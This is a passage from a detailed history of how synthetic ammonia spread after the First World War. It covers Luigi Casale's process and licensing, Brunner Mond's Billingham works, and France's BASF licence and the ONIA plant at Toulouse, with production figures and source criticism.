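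Carburo had good reason to worry, but it was also willing to bargain because its patents on the cyanamide process were about to expire and synthetic ammonia offered it another way to make ammonium sulphate. In January 1921 Idros agreed to let Carburo inspect the plant. Carburo then took exclusive rights to the process for Italy, Romania and the countries of the former Austro-Hungarian Empire.

On 23 April 1921 the two companies turned Idros into a new firm, the Società Italiana per l'Ammoniaca Sintetica (SIAS), with a capital of 23 million lire. The deal gave Casale electricity, but he gave up control over his home market. Carburo invested 12 million lire and took charge of the industrial programme. Idros's old capital made up 6 million, and the remaining 5 million paid for the patent.

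Output at Terni grew quickly from a small base. A new converter brought it to 2 tonnes a day in September 1922, and extensions in 1923 and 1924 raised it to 7 or 8. In 1922 SIAS also leased an electrochemical works at nearby Nera Montoro that had been idle for some years. The site had hydropower, reusable machinery and workers with wartime experience in chemical plants. SIAS used it to test converters of 7.5 and later 20 tons a day, and regular production began there in 1925. Francisci and Travis equate the 7.5-ton capacity with 24,000 tons of nitrogen a year, but a converter of that size running every day would fix only about 2,250.

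### Rivers instead of coal

Italy had hardly any coal, so a process that made hydrogen from coke would have replaced imports of fertilizer with imports of fuel. It did have hydroelectric stations on fast rivers in the Alps and Apennines. Italy also needed the nitrogen. Before the war, its farmers used half as much nitrate per hectare as French farmers and an eighth as much as German farmers. During the war, the closing of the Dardanelles cut off wheat from Russia and Romania.

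Casale's plants used most of their hydrogen to make ammonia and burned the rest in air to obtain nitrogen. The burning hydrogen combined with the oxygen to form water, which condensed and left the nitrogen behind. In theory, a tonne of ammonia requires nearly 2,000 cubic metres of hydrogen, plus 350 to burn off the oxygen. Casale allowed a total of 2,600 in practice. At 5.2 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, producing this hydrogen took 13,500 kilowatt-hours, or 49 gigajoules, per tonne of ammonia, excluding power for the compressors.

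This agrees well with Rouwenhorst and colleagues, who put electrolytic ammonia in the 1920s at 48 to 50 gigajoules a tonne and coal-based ammonia at 95 to 100. But the comparison makes electrolysis look more efficient than it was, because it counts a gigajoule of electricity as equal to a gigajoule of coal. Most coal-fired power stations then turned less than a quarter of the coal's heat into electricity. Electrolysis on coal power would have used more than 200 gigajoules of coal for each tonne of ammonia, at least twice as much as water gas. Electrolysis made sense only where hydroelectric power was cheap.

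The energy saving over older electrical methods also varied. Rouwenhorst and colleagues estimate that electrolytic ammonia took about 57 gigajoules per tonne of nitrogen, a quarter of what the arc process needed but slightly more than cyanamide. They say ammonia synthesis replaced both methods because it used less energy, but that explains only why it replaced the arc process. They also mention that an ammonia plant cost less to build, which is a more convincing reason. Cyanamide also needed coke, and an extra step to turn it into ammonium sulphate.

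Electrolysis suited small works in particular. The hydrogen came out so pure that the plant needed none of Oppau's long sequence of washes, and operators could stop and start it easily. At the size typical of the 1920s, under 100 tonnes a day, an electrolytic plant cost about 4,940 dollars for each tonne of yearly capacity and a coal-based one 4,560, in 2020 money. With larger plants the gap widened. The cost of equipment for making hydrogen from fossil fuel typically rises only with the 0.6th power of its capacity:

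cost ∝ capacity^0.6

A plant with ten times the capacity therefore costs about four times as much, which cuts the capital cost per tonne by 60 per cent. Building bigger saves much less with electrolysis, because a larger plant mostly needs more cells of the same kind. By the late 1920s a works making a few tonnes a day could no longer compete with the big coal-based factories.

Even so, electrolysis grew more common as companies built larger hydropower plants. Water gas supplied the hydrogen for 89 per cent of the world's synthetic ammonia in 1926–27, so electrolysis can have supplied no more than 11 per cent. By 1930 its share was about 30 per cent. Rouwenhorst and colleagues describe the 1930 figure as a share of capacity in one place and of production in another. The two could have been quite different, because the industry could make more ammonia than it could sell. The Casale process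 did not account for all of the growth. The largest electrolytic plant, Norsk Hydro's at Rjukan, used the Haber-Bosch process, and the largest in Italy, at Merano, used a process by another Italian, Giacomo Fauser.

### A company that sold plants

On 27 April 1921, four days after the founding of SIAS, Casale and Leprestre set up Ammonia Casale SA in Lugano, Switzerland, to own and license the patents abroad. The company was tiny, with two hundred shares of 500 francs each, of which Leprestre held 90 and Casale 78. Two others on record, a colonel turned merchant and a local architect, sat on the board with Leprestre.

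A licensee usually received the sole right to the process in a country or region. It could also buy the main equipment from Ammonia Casale, which mattered because few engineering firms had ever built anything for 800 atmospheres. In 1922 Pignone of Florence brought out the first commercial compressor suited to the process. The Italian subsidiary of Armstrong Whitworth, a British engineering company, made converters near Naples, and the Terni steelworks probably made them too. Some customers built their own converters from Casale's design. Licensees who bought the machinery with the licence also got much of the know-how that BASF had left out of its patents.

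The Japanese cyanamide maker Nichitsu became the first licensee in December 1921. In the United States, Casale's backers tried to run a factory themselves, the Niagara Ammonia Company, which failed and passed to Du Pont in 1927. In Europe the process spread through licences. Emptoz names the chemical company Kuhlmann as its user in France, and Travis mentions plants in Belgium. The table lists the European plants for which Rouwenhorst and colleagues record a capacity, with yearly figures converted to daily ones at 350 working days a year.

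| Plant | Start | Tonnes of ammonia a day |
|---|---|---|
| Terni, Italy (SIAS) | 1922 | 2, rising to 7 or 8 by 1924 |
| Saint-Auban, France | after 1922 | about 10 from 1927 |
| Sabiñánigo, Spain | 1925 | about 14 |
| Visp, Switzerland | 1927 | about 8, from two converters |
| Dugi Rat, Yugoslavia (state-owned) | in the 1920s or later | 11 |

The table lists only hydropower plants, so it leaves out most of Casale's French business. Saint-Auban accounted for only about a tenth of the 33,000 tonnes a year that his French licensees could make by the late 1920s. If that figure is for ammonia, the licensees in France, Spain, Switzerland and Yugoslavia, including the French plants missing from the table, could make about 130 tonnes a day. Oppau and Leuna together made 650 tonnes a day in 1918. Casale had broken Germany's technical monopoly in one country after another, but his licensees' plants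 were far too small to threaten Germany's market share.

### Why a lone inventor got ahead

Francisci and Travis's account shows that Casale had a lot of help, although they call him a lone inventor. Idros gave him a workplace, Rumianca gave him hydrogen, and Leprestre found the money. He also benefited from the end of the war, which left Italy with hydrogen cells, compressors and power stations that had lost their customers. BASF had had to pay for nearly everything it used. Like Claude, Casale knew from the start that the synthesis worked on an industrial scale. His first apparatus followed Haber's method closely, including the recirculation of the gas.

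Casale's converter partly explains why he beat large firms that had the same knowledge and more money. Air Liquide had far better laboratories, but Claude had committed to a layout that required a high yield from every pass and special alloys to withstand it. Casale's design put less strain on both the catalyst and the steel, and by 1922 he had a dependable plant to show visitors.

I find the commercial explanation at least as persuasive, because even a good converter would not have spread so fast if customers had had other choices. BASF would not sell its process, and Claude's plants were still giving trouble. The American company Allied Chemical did not license its own process. Montecatini, Italy's dominant fertilizer producer, owned Fauser's process and kept it inside the country until 1926. Casale therefore had few serious competitors for foreign orders for about five years. BASF would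 have seen a new factory in Spain or Japan as a lost customer, but Ammonia Casale had no large fertilizer business to protect and earned income from it.

Travis's *Luigi Casale's enterprise* (2022) goes further and traces the heritage of the whole modern ammonia industry to Casale. This overstates his role, since the catalyst and the recycle loop came from Germany, but it fairly describes the trade in ammonia plants. Casale did less well in Italy. Guido Donegani, the head of Montecatini, advised Carburo and knew the Casale process intimately, yet he chose Fauser's. Francisci and Travis think the lawsuit with Rumianca may have put him off.

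Cyanamide makers abroad were natural customers because they already owned hydropower and sold fertilizer. Enrico Cairo of Carburo, the company that had once cut off Casale's electricity, introduced Casale to the founder of Nichitsu.

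## Britain: copying the German process at Billingham

Brunner Mond, Britain's largest soda manufacturer, set out to build BASF's process, whereas Claude and Casale had got round BASF's refusal to license by designing their own. The British government had acquired the site, at Billingham on the River Tees in north-east England, for the same purpose during the war. Some of Brunner Mond's staff had spent three weeks inside BASF's Oppau plant in 1919, but Billingham did not start production until December 1923.

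### Two years in the laboratory

The Ministry of Munitions began its own research on ammonia synthesis in July 1916. Frederick Kellaway, a junior minister, described the results to the House of Commons on 2 May 1918. He said that the German process was world-famous but that nobody outside Germany knew the details that made it work commercially (Hansard, 1918). BASF's British patents were vague on these points, according to Kellaway, so the ministry's chemists had to work out the details themselves. After nearly two years they had about twelve patents on modifications and had only just reached the stage where a factory seemed possible.

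British researchers had to measure, among other things, how well the hot gas leaving a converter could warm the gas going in, a problem BASF had solved before the war. In April 1918, Greenwood and Hobbs reported how fast compressed nitrogen and hydrogen transferred heat in a simple exchanger.

The ministry could have chosen the cyanamide process, which several countries already used, and its own Nitrogen Products Committee recommended a cyanamide scheme. Kellaway said no one could supply the equipment in reasonable time without crippling other war work. Manufacturers had also proposed schemes, but either withdrew them or failed to convince the committee that the plants could survive foreign competition after the war.

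In *The Nitrogen Industry*, Partington and Parker (1922) scathingly called Britain the one Allied country that had failed to do its share in fixing nitrogen. They thought cyanamide was the safest choice for a country in a hurry because the process had been thoroughly tested. Britain had Chilean nitrate throughout the war, but they point out that the ships carrying it could have carried food instead. Kellaway's point about equipment is a fair answer to them, but his point about foreign competition is weaker, since a factory that shortened the war or saved shipping would have been worth having even if it closed in 1919.

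### Foundations on the Tees

On 22 March 1918 the ministry received approval for a factory at Billingham that would eventually make 60,000 tons of ammonium nitrate a year. That output would have required about 25,500 tons of ammonia a year, or 70 tons a day, roughly a ninth of what Oppau and Leuna were making by the end of the war.

According to Hansard (1925), shortages of labour and building materials held up the work. By the Armistice the ministry had bought land, made roads, laid foundations and ordered some of the plant, committing about £1 million in total.

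The shortages probably made little difference to the war. The Armistice came less than eight months after the approval, and BASF had needed eleven months to build Leuna even with a complete design and experienced staff, which the British lacked. The ministry's late start mattered more, as it did not begin its research until almost two years into the war.

### Three weeks at Oppau

The Armistice left Oppau in the French zone of occupation, where Allied officers and chemists could visit it. The Ministry of Munitions planned four missions to Germany, including one for chemicals. According to Hansard, the military authorities found it hard to handle parties of more than six or eight. Harold Hartley wrote the report of a British mission to munitions factories in the occupied zone. *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)* (Travis, 2015) draws on his report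 for Germany's ammonia output at the end of the war.

Staff from Brunner Mond took part in a technical mission that, according to Partington and Parker, spent three weeks at Oppau and met "some obstruction". A minister said in 1925 that the report from the government's commission to Oppau had arrived in February 1919. This may have been the technical mission's report or an earlier one.

Stories that the visitors' notes were stolen are doubtful. Partington and Parker wrote within three years of the visit and mention no theft. They assumed that the mission had learned a good deal, and complained that its findings were private although the public had paid most of its expenses.

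Their own description of Oppau, which draws on other sources, suggests what a well-informed outsider could find out. They were sure of the sizes of things but much less sure of what was inside them.

| | Stated as fact | Given as probable |
|---|---|---|
| Converter | Two steel forgings bolted together, each 6 metres long, with an 80-centimetre bore and 18-centimetre walls | A close-fitting liner, perhaps with two looser sheaths inside it |
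| Temperature | 300 to 400 °C at the outer wall | About 600 °C at the catalyst |
| Hydrogen catalyst | Active for two years | Oxides of iron and chromium |
| Starting up | | Letting in oxygen, or electric heating |

Some of these guesses were good, but the catalyst temperature was about 100 °C too high. Designing a plant around the higher figure would have halved the best possible yield and put more strain on the steel. The description of the converter also leaves out the small holes Bosch put in the outer jacket, and the lining was little use without them.

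Brunner Mond's investigators presumably saw more than this, and the company also had samples. At Northwich, its base in Cheshire, the chemist H. E. Jones analysed catalysts that arrived from Germany between February and August 1919, and he was still examining Oppau catalysts in May 1920. Analysis could identify the promoters and their proportions, but it was less useful for learning how BASF had prepared the material, which also affects how well a catalyst works and how long it lasts. American officers visited Oppau in 1919 too, and Travis thinks they probably took their samples secretly.

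The steel also needed work. In December 1919 H. A. Humphrey, a Brunner Mond engineer, reported tests of chrome-vanadium steel at temperatures from about 20 to 650 °C. Brunner Mond exchanged such results with the Solvay Process Company, an American associate.

### "Like a pound of tea"

In July 1919 the government still had not decided what to do with Billingham (Hansard, 1919). It took the question to the Cabinet in October. Officials had concluded that the wartime scheme would need major changes because of what they had learned since the Armistice, particularly about chemical works in the occupied area. This suggests that the wartime design was weak, although the ministry had guarded it closely because it thought the enemy might profit from it.

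The Cabinet agreed to advertise the site, provided that the buyer safeguarded the supply of nitric acid for explosives. Brunner Mond was the only suitable applicant. Others in the trade doubted that the process would be of much use outside Germany. The president of the British Nitrogen and Carbide Company thought the plants it required were too costly and complicated for countries without great technical skill. Brunner Mond had some relevant experience, because its main business, making soda by the Solvay process, also involved handling large quantities of ammonia and carbon dioxide.

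The two sides signed the contract on 22 April 1920. The government promised to give the buyer all its information about the processes, including the confidential report on Oppau. The government never disclosed the price.

In 1925 John Beckett, the Labour MP for Gateshead, made this into a minor scandal. He alleged that members of the Oppau commission had left government service for well-paid jobs with the buyer, and that the government had thrown in the German process "like a pound of tea". No inquiry followed. Beckett also asked whether Lieutenant-Colonel Pollitt, a director of the new company, had been on the commission. According to Hansard, the war secretary replied that he had "not the slightest idea". Ministers refused to name the commission's members even after some of them had written to the press about the affair.

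Walter Guinness, a Treasury minister, told the Commons that the information from Oppau was "practically valueless" and that nobody in Britain was using it. This is hard to believe, because his own written answer of the same day lists information from the occupied area among the reasons for abandoning the wartime scheme, and confirms that the contract gave Brunner Mond access to the report. Guinness also had a motive to play down the information, since he was defending the sale against the charge that the state had given away something valuable. He may have been right about 1925, when Brunner Mond had a working plant and little need for a six-year-old report.

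According to Victor Parke, a chemist who later wrote a history of Billingham, the Brunner Mond group's report and plans were secret even from Lord Moulton's colleagues in government. Moulton had run Britain's wartime supply of explosives.

### From pilot plant to ICI

Brunner Mond formed a subsidiary, Synthetic Ammonia and Nitrates, to build the works, and hired the government's main scientists and engineers. The works were to produce 100 tons of ammonia a day. According to *Synthetic Ammonia and Nitrates*, a Grace's Guide chronology based on contemporary newspapers and engineering journals, the subsidiary's staff visited full-scale plants in Germany, France and the United States, and an experimental British plant run by a Dr Maxted. An explosives company agreed to take ammonia from Billingham and invest in equipment to turn it into nitric acid.

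The same chronology reports that a pilot plant at Runcorn, in Cheshire, proved the process in 1921. Grace's Guide's *ICI Billingham Division* puts the first pilot plant at Winnington, near Northwich, in 1920. Both may be right, if Winnington had a small unit and Runcorn a larger one. The Runcorn site belonged to Castner-Kellner, which made caustic soda by electrolysis and so had by-product hydrogen, as Rumianca did in Italy. This made the site convenient for testing converters and pumps. But if the pilot plant ran on that hydrogen, which was already fairly pure, it did not test the many steps needed to make clean hydrogen from coke.

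Like Brunner Mond, the Cumberland Coal, Power and Chemicals Company wanted to make synthetic ammonia in Britain. In 1920 it announced that it had acquired the British rights to Claude's process. It planned a £2.5 million company and a first unit near Workington making 50,000 tons of ammonium sulphate a year, equivalent to about 35 tons of ammonia a day. In March 1922 Partington and Parker wrote that Britain was still the only great power without a synthetic nitrogen plant. Three years later the minister of agriculture, Edward Wood, knew of only one such plant working on a commercial scale, the one at Billingham, so buying a process had not put Cumberland ahead of Brunner Mond.

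Billingham began production in December 1923. In March 1925, according to Hansard, Wood put its output at about 120 tons a day. He was answering a question about fertilizer, so he almost certainly meant ammonium sulphate, which would be equivalent to 31 tons of ammonia. That was less than a third of the output planned in 1920, and about what one and a half of Oppau's converters could produce. At the selling price of 14 guineas a ton, the sulphate was worth roughly £640,000 a year.

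The company was already expanding. It had an authorised capital of £5 million, and in 1925 the government guaranteed £2 million of credit for it under a scheme meant to create work quickly. According to Hansard, Beckett complained that a firm with such a rich parent hardly needed the help, and Guinness replied that the work would have gone more slowly without the guarantee.

At the end of 1926 Brunner Mond merged with three other companies to form Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), which chose fertilizer as its main area of growth. A large extension at Billingham followed in 1928. *Imperial Chemical Industries PLC*, a short company history, puts the cost of the fertilizer plant at £20 million, or 10 per cent of ICI's capital. These figures imply a capital of £200 million, about three times what ICI started with. If the £20 million is right, the plant took far more than 10 per cent. By 1932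 the works employed about 5,000 people, as many as Oppau had during the war. The extra capacity came into use just as the Depression reduced demand for fertilizer, and ICI soon joined its German rival in a cartel.

### Nearly five years from inspection to production

| | Start | First production | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASF, from Haber's bench to Oppau | March 1909 | September 1913 | 4 years 6 months |
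| BASF, building Leuna | May 1916 | April 1917 | 11 months |
| Brunner Mond, from the report on Oppau | February 1919 | December 1923 | 4 years 10 months |
| Brunner Mond, from buying the site | April 1920 | December 1923 | 3 years 8 months |

Brunner Mond took slightly longer to copy the Oppau process than BASF had taken to invent it. Engineering accounted for only part of that time. For the first fourteen months nobody knew who would own Billingham, and after that the company was risking its own money in peacetime, while BASF had built Leuna with state subsidies to supply an army at war.

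Leuna is still a useful comparison, because its first stage was almost exactly the size that Brunner Mond planned. Travis gives its initial capacity as 36,000 tons a year, or just under 100 tons a day. BASF built it in a quarter of the time that Brunner Mond took from buying the site to making its first ammonia, a difference of 33 months. Some of that difference must be due to money and urgency. The rest arose because Brunner Mond lacked know-how and had to test catalysts and steels, build pilot plants, and get compressors and circulating pumps working at Runcorn and Billingham.

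Production was not yet steady in December 1923 either. The first firm output figure dates from March 1925, six years after the report on Oppau, and even then the works was far below its planned size. Partington and Parker's account of Oppau suggests why. They had heard of more than seventy explosions there since it opened, and they wrote that its pressures, temperatures and gas mixtures needed extremely careful control. Brunner Mond's operators had to learn that control, which took much longer than it took a visitor to note the need for it.

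### "Chemists and engineers in uniform"

Caro made his charge of theft in Berlin on 24 January 1927, when Billingham had been running for three years. According to *Non-BASF Ammonia Technologies*, he said that other countries had used "chemists and engineers in uniform" after the war. He exempted Claude and Casale from the charge, but not Brunner Mond.

Caro was largely right about the uniforms. The Ministry of Munitions had sent the commission, an occupying army had let it in, and the report had gone to a private competitor of BASF. Guinness defended this by citing Article 172 of the Treaty of Versailles, which required Germany to disclose to the Allied governments how it made explosives and similar chemicals. The article gave the British government a legal claim to the information, but it is a weaker justification for passing that information to a company that meant to sell fertilizer.

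Anyone could read the patents, so the word "stolen" fits them badly. Brunner Mond wanted the know-how from Oppau. British work had begun before the occupation. Travis traces most of the rival processes to research that started between 1916 and 1918, and the ministry's dozen patents date from those years. Brunner Mond then carried out its own catalyst analyses and steel tests and built its own pilot plants. Travis lists its process alongside those of Casale, Claude and Fauser as one of the foundations of the post-war industry.

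Listing Brunner Mond's process alongside Casale's and Claude's gives it too much credit. Casale's converter and Claude's operating pressure were new ideas, whereas Brunner Mond made the German process work in Britain, with many original details. The government had dropped a more independent British design after seeing the German one.

Caro also said that most of the new factories were built out of political rather than economic necessity. This was partly true of Britain. The Cabinet wanted a secure source of nitric acid for explosives, and the Treasury guaranteed some of the company's credit. But after the war the government gave up its own research, sold the site and left a private firm to take most of the risk. In July 1923, five months before his own company opened a nitrogen factory, Humphrey had predicted that such factories would spread beyond Germany unless BASF kept its monopoly.

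## France: a licence won at the peace and a state plant in Toulouse

Unlike Brunner Mond, the French government obtained a promise from BASF to help build a factory. Carl Bosch signed the agreement on 11 November 1919, a year after the Armistice. Yet no French plant made ammonia in BASF's converters until about 1931. Most French companies did not want the German process, and the state's own factory at Toulouse started with Casale's converters.

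### What Article 297 covered

Histories of the French industry usually trace the licence to Article 297 of the Treaty of Versailles. Gannon (2021), in *La refondation de l'industrie chimique française de l'azote*, writes that the article required Germany to grant its patents to the Allies. Erik Langlinay says much the same in his chapter of *Entre reconstruction et mutations*, edited by Emptoz, Fauque and Breysse (2018).

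Article 297 let each Allied government keep and sell off German property only within its own territory. The Office of the Historian's *Annex (1 to 15)*, which reproduces the treaty's detailed provisions, shows that this property included patents. France could therefore take over BASF's French patents, but the article gave it no claim on anything at Oppau or Leuna.

Article 306, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Section VII.—Industrial property (Art. 306 to 311)*, allowed the Allies to impose licences on German patents for national defence or in the public interest, in return for reasonable royalties. This suited a government that wanted to use a patent rather than sell it. The draft of 7 May 1919 had no clause on royalties, and the German delegation complained that the Allies could take German inventions without paying. The Allies probably added the clause in reply.

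A French decree of January 1920 then let any company in France apply for a licence under a German-owned French patent. This right was worth little for ammonia, because BASF's main patents were due to expire in 1923 and 1924. Neither article obliged BASF to teach anyone how to run the process.

French chemists had already tried to learn BASF's methods for themselves. In June 1919 a French military controller at Ludwigshafen told the chemist Albin Haller that BASF used reduced iron as the catalyst for ammonia, and iron oxide with bismuth for nitric acid. But according to Gannon, BASF's managers and engineers, supported by the inter-Allied commission, passively resisted the French missions. The visitors left knowing that they lacked the *tours de main*, the practical tricks of the trade.

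### Five million francs for know-how

Georges Patart signed for France. He was a chemist and military engineer who had taken over the Service des Poudres, the state explosives service, that July. In March 1924 he told the Senate that the government had not paid for patents, which it already controlled, but for instructions on how to use them. Gannon and Langlinay between them give these terms:

| | Terms of November 1919 |
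|---|---|
| Licence fee | 5 million francs in two payments (BASF had asked for 50 million) |
| Royalty | A charge on each kilogram of nitrogen, starting once output reached 30 tonnes of nitrogen a day |
| Duration | 15 years from that point |
| BASF's obligations | To reveal the process and send chemists and engineers to help build plants in France |
| What the German companies kept | Their factories in Germany and most of their other secrets |

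Thirty tonnes of nitrogen equals about 37 tonnes of ammonia. Royalties began at this figure, which was not a capacity that BASF guaranteed. Langlinay says that the agreement ran for only five years and that France had to ratify it before November 1924. Both durations could be right if France had five years to take up the offer and the 15 years began with full production.

The German companies benefited from two related deals. In one, they agreed to help France's national dye company in exchange for about 6 million Swiss francs and half its net profits for 25 years. In the other, which concerned reparations, German negotiators replaced the Allies' treaty right to a quarter of Germany's current output of dyes and nitrogen with a promise to supply these products at favourable prices. According to Gannon, the Allies took an average of only 7 per cent between 1920 and 1925.

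BASF got a tenth of the fee it had wanted, but it kept Oppau and Leuna, which were worth far more. It also gave up less than the terms suggest, because by 1924 it was refusing to pass on later improvements or accept liability for accidents. It wanted royalties even if France never installed the process.

### Bosch and the wall

According to a popular story, someone saw Bosch in June 1919 climbing the wall of the park at Versailles where the German delegation was staying, on his way to a secret meeting with a French official. In the usual account of what followed, given by the Société chimique de France (2019), Bosch knew that BASF had written its patents to be unintelligible to outsiders and that destroying the German factories would not help French industry, so he traded the process for the factories' survival.

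Gannon repeats the story of the wall, but his source is an online article worded almost identically to the Société chimique's account, so the two are not independent. The meeting itself is plausible, since Gannon names the official as Louis Frossard, a chemist on the commission that supervised German chemical works, and says that Frossard later introduced Bosch to Patart. But Bosch cannot have settled the matter that night, because Patart took up his post only on 23 July, almost a month after Germany signed the treaty, and the agreement came in November.

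The survival of the German works was part of the bargain, as the popular account says. According to Llopart (2021), in *The French Nitrogen Industry during the Interwar Period*, French manufacturers refused the patents, so Parliament created a state company. The popular account misleadingly suggests that the manufacturers took up the patents and that German engineers then helped them build.

### Why private firms declined

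The refusal was not immediate. In May 1919 Louis Loucheur, the minister for industrial reconstruction, launched a company to exploit the Haber process. Its members included Saint-Gobain, Kuhlmann, the Lens coal mines and the engineering firm Schneider. But Saint-Gobain also had an understanding with Air Liquide about Claude's research. Its board thought that cheap ammonia, combined with the Solvay process for soda, could bring it "the Empire of the world" in soda and nitrogen. Two days before the treaty was signed, Saint-Gobain and Air Liquide founded Grande Paroisse.

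Grande Paroisse hired Louis Lheure, Patart's predecessor at the explosives service, as its director-general. In April Lheure had wanted France to demand the Haber process from Germany. By July he preferred to wait and see how the rival processes turned out, and he resigned when he could not persuade Loucheur. His friend Patart replaced him, and for the next few years the two men argued for opposite sides.

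A smaller group of companies around Kuhlmann remained interested in BASF's process, but the army needed any factory that could supply nitric acid for explosives to be safe from invasion. In 1920 the war minister, André Lefèvre, therefore chose Toulouse, nearly 800 kilometres from the German border. Gannon says that Solvay and the Lens mines left the group over the government's insistence on a remote site. Lens had its coal in the far north and presumably had little to gain from a factory in the south-west.

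Politicians hesitated too. In April 1921 the finance minister, Paul Doumer, said that the state should not use the Haber process to compete with Claude's. Lheure made the same argument to a meeting of civil engineers in May 1922, when he asked the state to stay neutral and objected to a plan to guarantee the returns of an industrial group that would then take no risks. The complaint was fair, since Grande Paroisse was risking its own capital, but the company also stood to gain from having no state-backed rival.

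### What Patart and Lheure disagreed about

Patart made his case at two of the civil engineers' meetings that spring. He expected that Oppau and Leuna would soon produce 300,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year, more than four times what France had consumed before the war. No other process had worked on anything like that scale. He also argued that France could no longer count on controlling the seas and so needed a domestic source of fertilizer and explosives.

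Patart agreed that very high pressure was an advance and gave Claude credit for daring to use it. But he objected to Claude's layout, in which gas passed through a series of converters instead of going round a recycle loop. He calculated that this raised the cost of compression by nearly 28 per cent and the cost of the converters by at least 23 per cent. He also warned that the failure of one converter would disrupt the others.

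The 28 per cent probably comes from assuming three passes at 40 per cent conversion. These would convert 78 per cent of the gas, so a plant that threw away the rest would have to compress 1.28 times as much gas (1 / 0.78) for the same output. In the four-stage plant that Ernst described, the extra gas would be only about 15 per cent, and less if the plant recovered the hydrogen in the leftover gas, as Ernst says it did. Patart seems to have overstated the extra compression, though he was right about the principle, and Claude's successors did eventually add a loop.

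Lheure did not dispute Patart's reasoning. He reworked the costs and concluded that nitrogen from Claude's process should be over 18 per cent cheaper than nitrogen from Haber's. He also said that the simplicity of Claude's plant suited French staff better than the "marvellous complexity" of the German one.

Both men could have been right, because they compared different things. Patart compared Claude's layout with a recycle loop, while Lheure compared the total cost of Claude's process with that of BASF's. If high pressure saved money and a loop saved more, the best choice was a process that had both, as Casale's did.

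### The law of 1924 and an Italian converter

Raymond Poincaré's government finally set up a national nitrogen company, the Office National Industriel de l'Azote (ONIA), by the law of 11 April 1924, weeks before it lost an election. Parliament voted 200 million francs to build ONIA's factory between 1924 and 1928. The company would supply the army with nitric acid in wartime and sell fertilizer as cheaply as possible in peacetime, to restrain the private producers' cartel. Llopart calls ONIA the first French state-owned plant to face market competition.

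The plan impressed people abroad before it had produced anything. In March 1924, three years before the Toulouse plant made any ammonia, a British MP asked whether the French measures were not already producing 120,000 tons of nitrates a year (Hansard (1924)).

That summer, a commission under Patart compared the Haber, Claude and Casale processes, using assumptions it described as the most favourable to Haber's. It estimated that BASF's Haber process would cost 18.5 million francs to install and 7.4 million a year to run. Claude's and Casale's would each cost 11.4 million to install and 6.1 million a year to run. Their running costs were 18 per cent lower than BASF's, almost exactly the saving Lheure had claimed for Claude's process. The estimates probably covered only the synthesis section, since the budget for the whole works was more than ten times as large.

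Talks with Grande Paroisse broke down over money. The company would charge no royalty on ammonia for military use but wanted 2.5 per cent on the rest, and the state offered 0.5 per cent. The commission had another reason to look elsewhere, as its patent adviser, Blétry, had reported in 1921 that Claude's patents were worthless because BASF had already patented the use of high pressure. He considered Casale's way of circulating gas inside the converter new.

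The commission chose Casale's converters and BASF's methods for making and purifying hydrogen. Patart supported the choice, stressing that the converters' cool outer shell could be made of ordinary steel. Gannon, Patart's great-grandson, writes that Patart succeeded in making Haber-Bosch the national choice. That is true of the 1919 agreement and the campaign for a state factory, but the converters Patart helped to select were Casale's.

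Patart then made the project riskier. He patented several methods of separating gases and set up a company, STEPI, to exploit them. On 4 November 1925 ONIA, which he headed as director-general, gave STEPI the contracts to extract nitrogen from the air and purify the hydrogen. STEPI planned to reach the necessary low temperature in four steps, with ammonia, ethylene, methane and nitrogen each cooling the next. It expected nitrogen to cost a quarter less than by Claude's method. But nobody had built such a plant, and the contract could not include a guarantee of performance.

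Twelve days later Patart resigned as director-general, explaining that he would be joining companies that might do business with ONIA or compete with it. He let the state use his patents free of charge, which reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it. An expert who examined the patents thought they mostly combined known methods.

By January 1926 ONIA's board regretted the whole approach. It held Patart partly responsible for poor relations with BASF, which had broken off again in February 1925. Two board members with ties to Kuhlmann, Paul Stahl and René-Paul Duchemin, said ONIA should have built at least one BASF unit.

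### Breakdowns at Toulouse

The factory started up on 10 April 1927, three years after the law. STEPI's equipment did not work properly, and a new unit for removing carbon monoxide absorbed only about a quarter of what its designers had expected, because the tower was too small to keep the gas in contact with the liquid for long enough. In the month to 10 April 1928, Toulouse made 637 tonnes of ammonia, or 20.5 tonnes a day, a quarter of the rate needed for the planned 30,000 tonnes a year.

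That spring a converter tube burst. ONIA stopped production on the advice of Casale's engineers, who suspected cracks in the other tubes. It tested those tubes with water at 1,200 atmospheres, one and a half times the highest working pressure, and they held. But when workers took one apart, they found four cracks inside, each about 10 centimetres long.

The French steelmaker Marine-Homécourt was having great difficulty making the tubes to specification. Patart had been right that Casale's design did not need special alloys, but forging ordinary steel to hold 800 atmospheres was still a rare skill. Grande Paroisse bought its tubes from Vickers, the British arms maker, and put its converters inside blockhouses in case they exploded, a precaution that had not been taken at the Toulouse plant.

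Private competitors were willing to help ONIA. In late 1927 Lheure visited the factory and told ONIA about a method used at Béthune to remove carbon monoxide by turning it into methanol. Patart, who had patented a methanol synthesis in 1921, was in dispute with the Béthune company over that method.

The board ordered a BASF purification unit in 1927 and decided in September 1928 to add BASF converters as well. German engineers came to Toulouse to install them. According to Langlinay, the plant made 42 tonnes between 15 May and 15 June 1931, using two of its six BASF converters. This must be a daily average, because each converter would then have made 21 tonnes a day, about the same as those at Oppau. A total of 42 tonnes for the month would have been far too little to fit the steady production that Langlinay describes.

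With German help, the new unit took less than three years from decision to regular output. Brunner Mond, without that help, took longer to get from buying its site to making its first ammonia. The comparison slightly overstates the value of German help, because Toulouse already had buildings and trained operators. It still suggests that the know-how France bought in 1919 was valuable, and that France lost most of the intervening time to politics and its own experiments.

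The factory became reliable just as the market collapsed. In January 1931 the board discussed closing it temporarily. Its six converters, at 21 tonnes a day each, could have made about 46,000 tonnes of ammonia a year. Roux and Douffiagues (1935), in *La politique de l'azote*, put ONIA's output of ammonium sulphate in 1931–32 at 80,000 tonnes, which needs only about 21,000 tonnes of ammonia. Private factories made 279,000 tonnes of sulphate that year.

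### French ammonia in 1927

In 1927 the licensed German process produced no ammonia in France. Toulouse was then making its ammonia in Casale converters. Emptoz lists Haber's process among the foundations of the French industry in the 1920s and places it at Toulouse. Roux and Douffiagues, both former or serving officials, also call Toulouse a Haber plant. That description was accurate by 1935 but not in 1927.

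The figures for the other processes are mostly capacities from the late 1920s, which set an upper limit on what the plants made.

| Process | Measure | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Casale, private plants | Capacity | 33,000 |
| Casale converters at Toulouse | Output, at the rate of spring 1928 | 7,500 |
| Claude, four finished plants | Capacity | 15,500 |
| BASF | Output in 1927 | 0 |

Output may have been far below capacity. Roux and Douffiagues report that French factories produced 71,700 tonnes of nitrogen in 1930, although the synthesis plants alone could have made 196,000.

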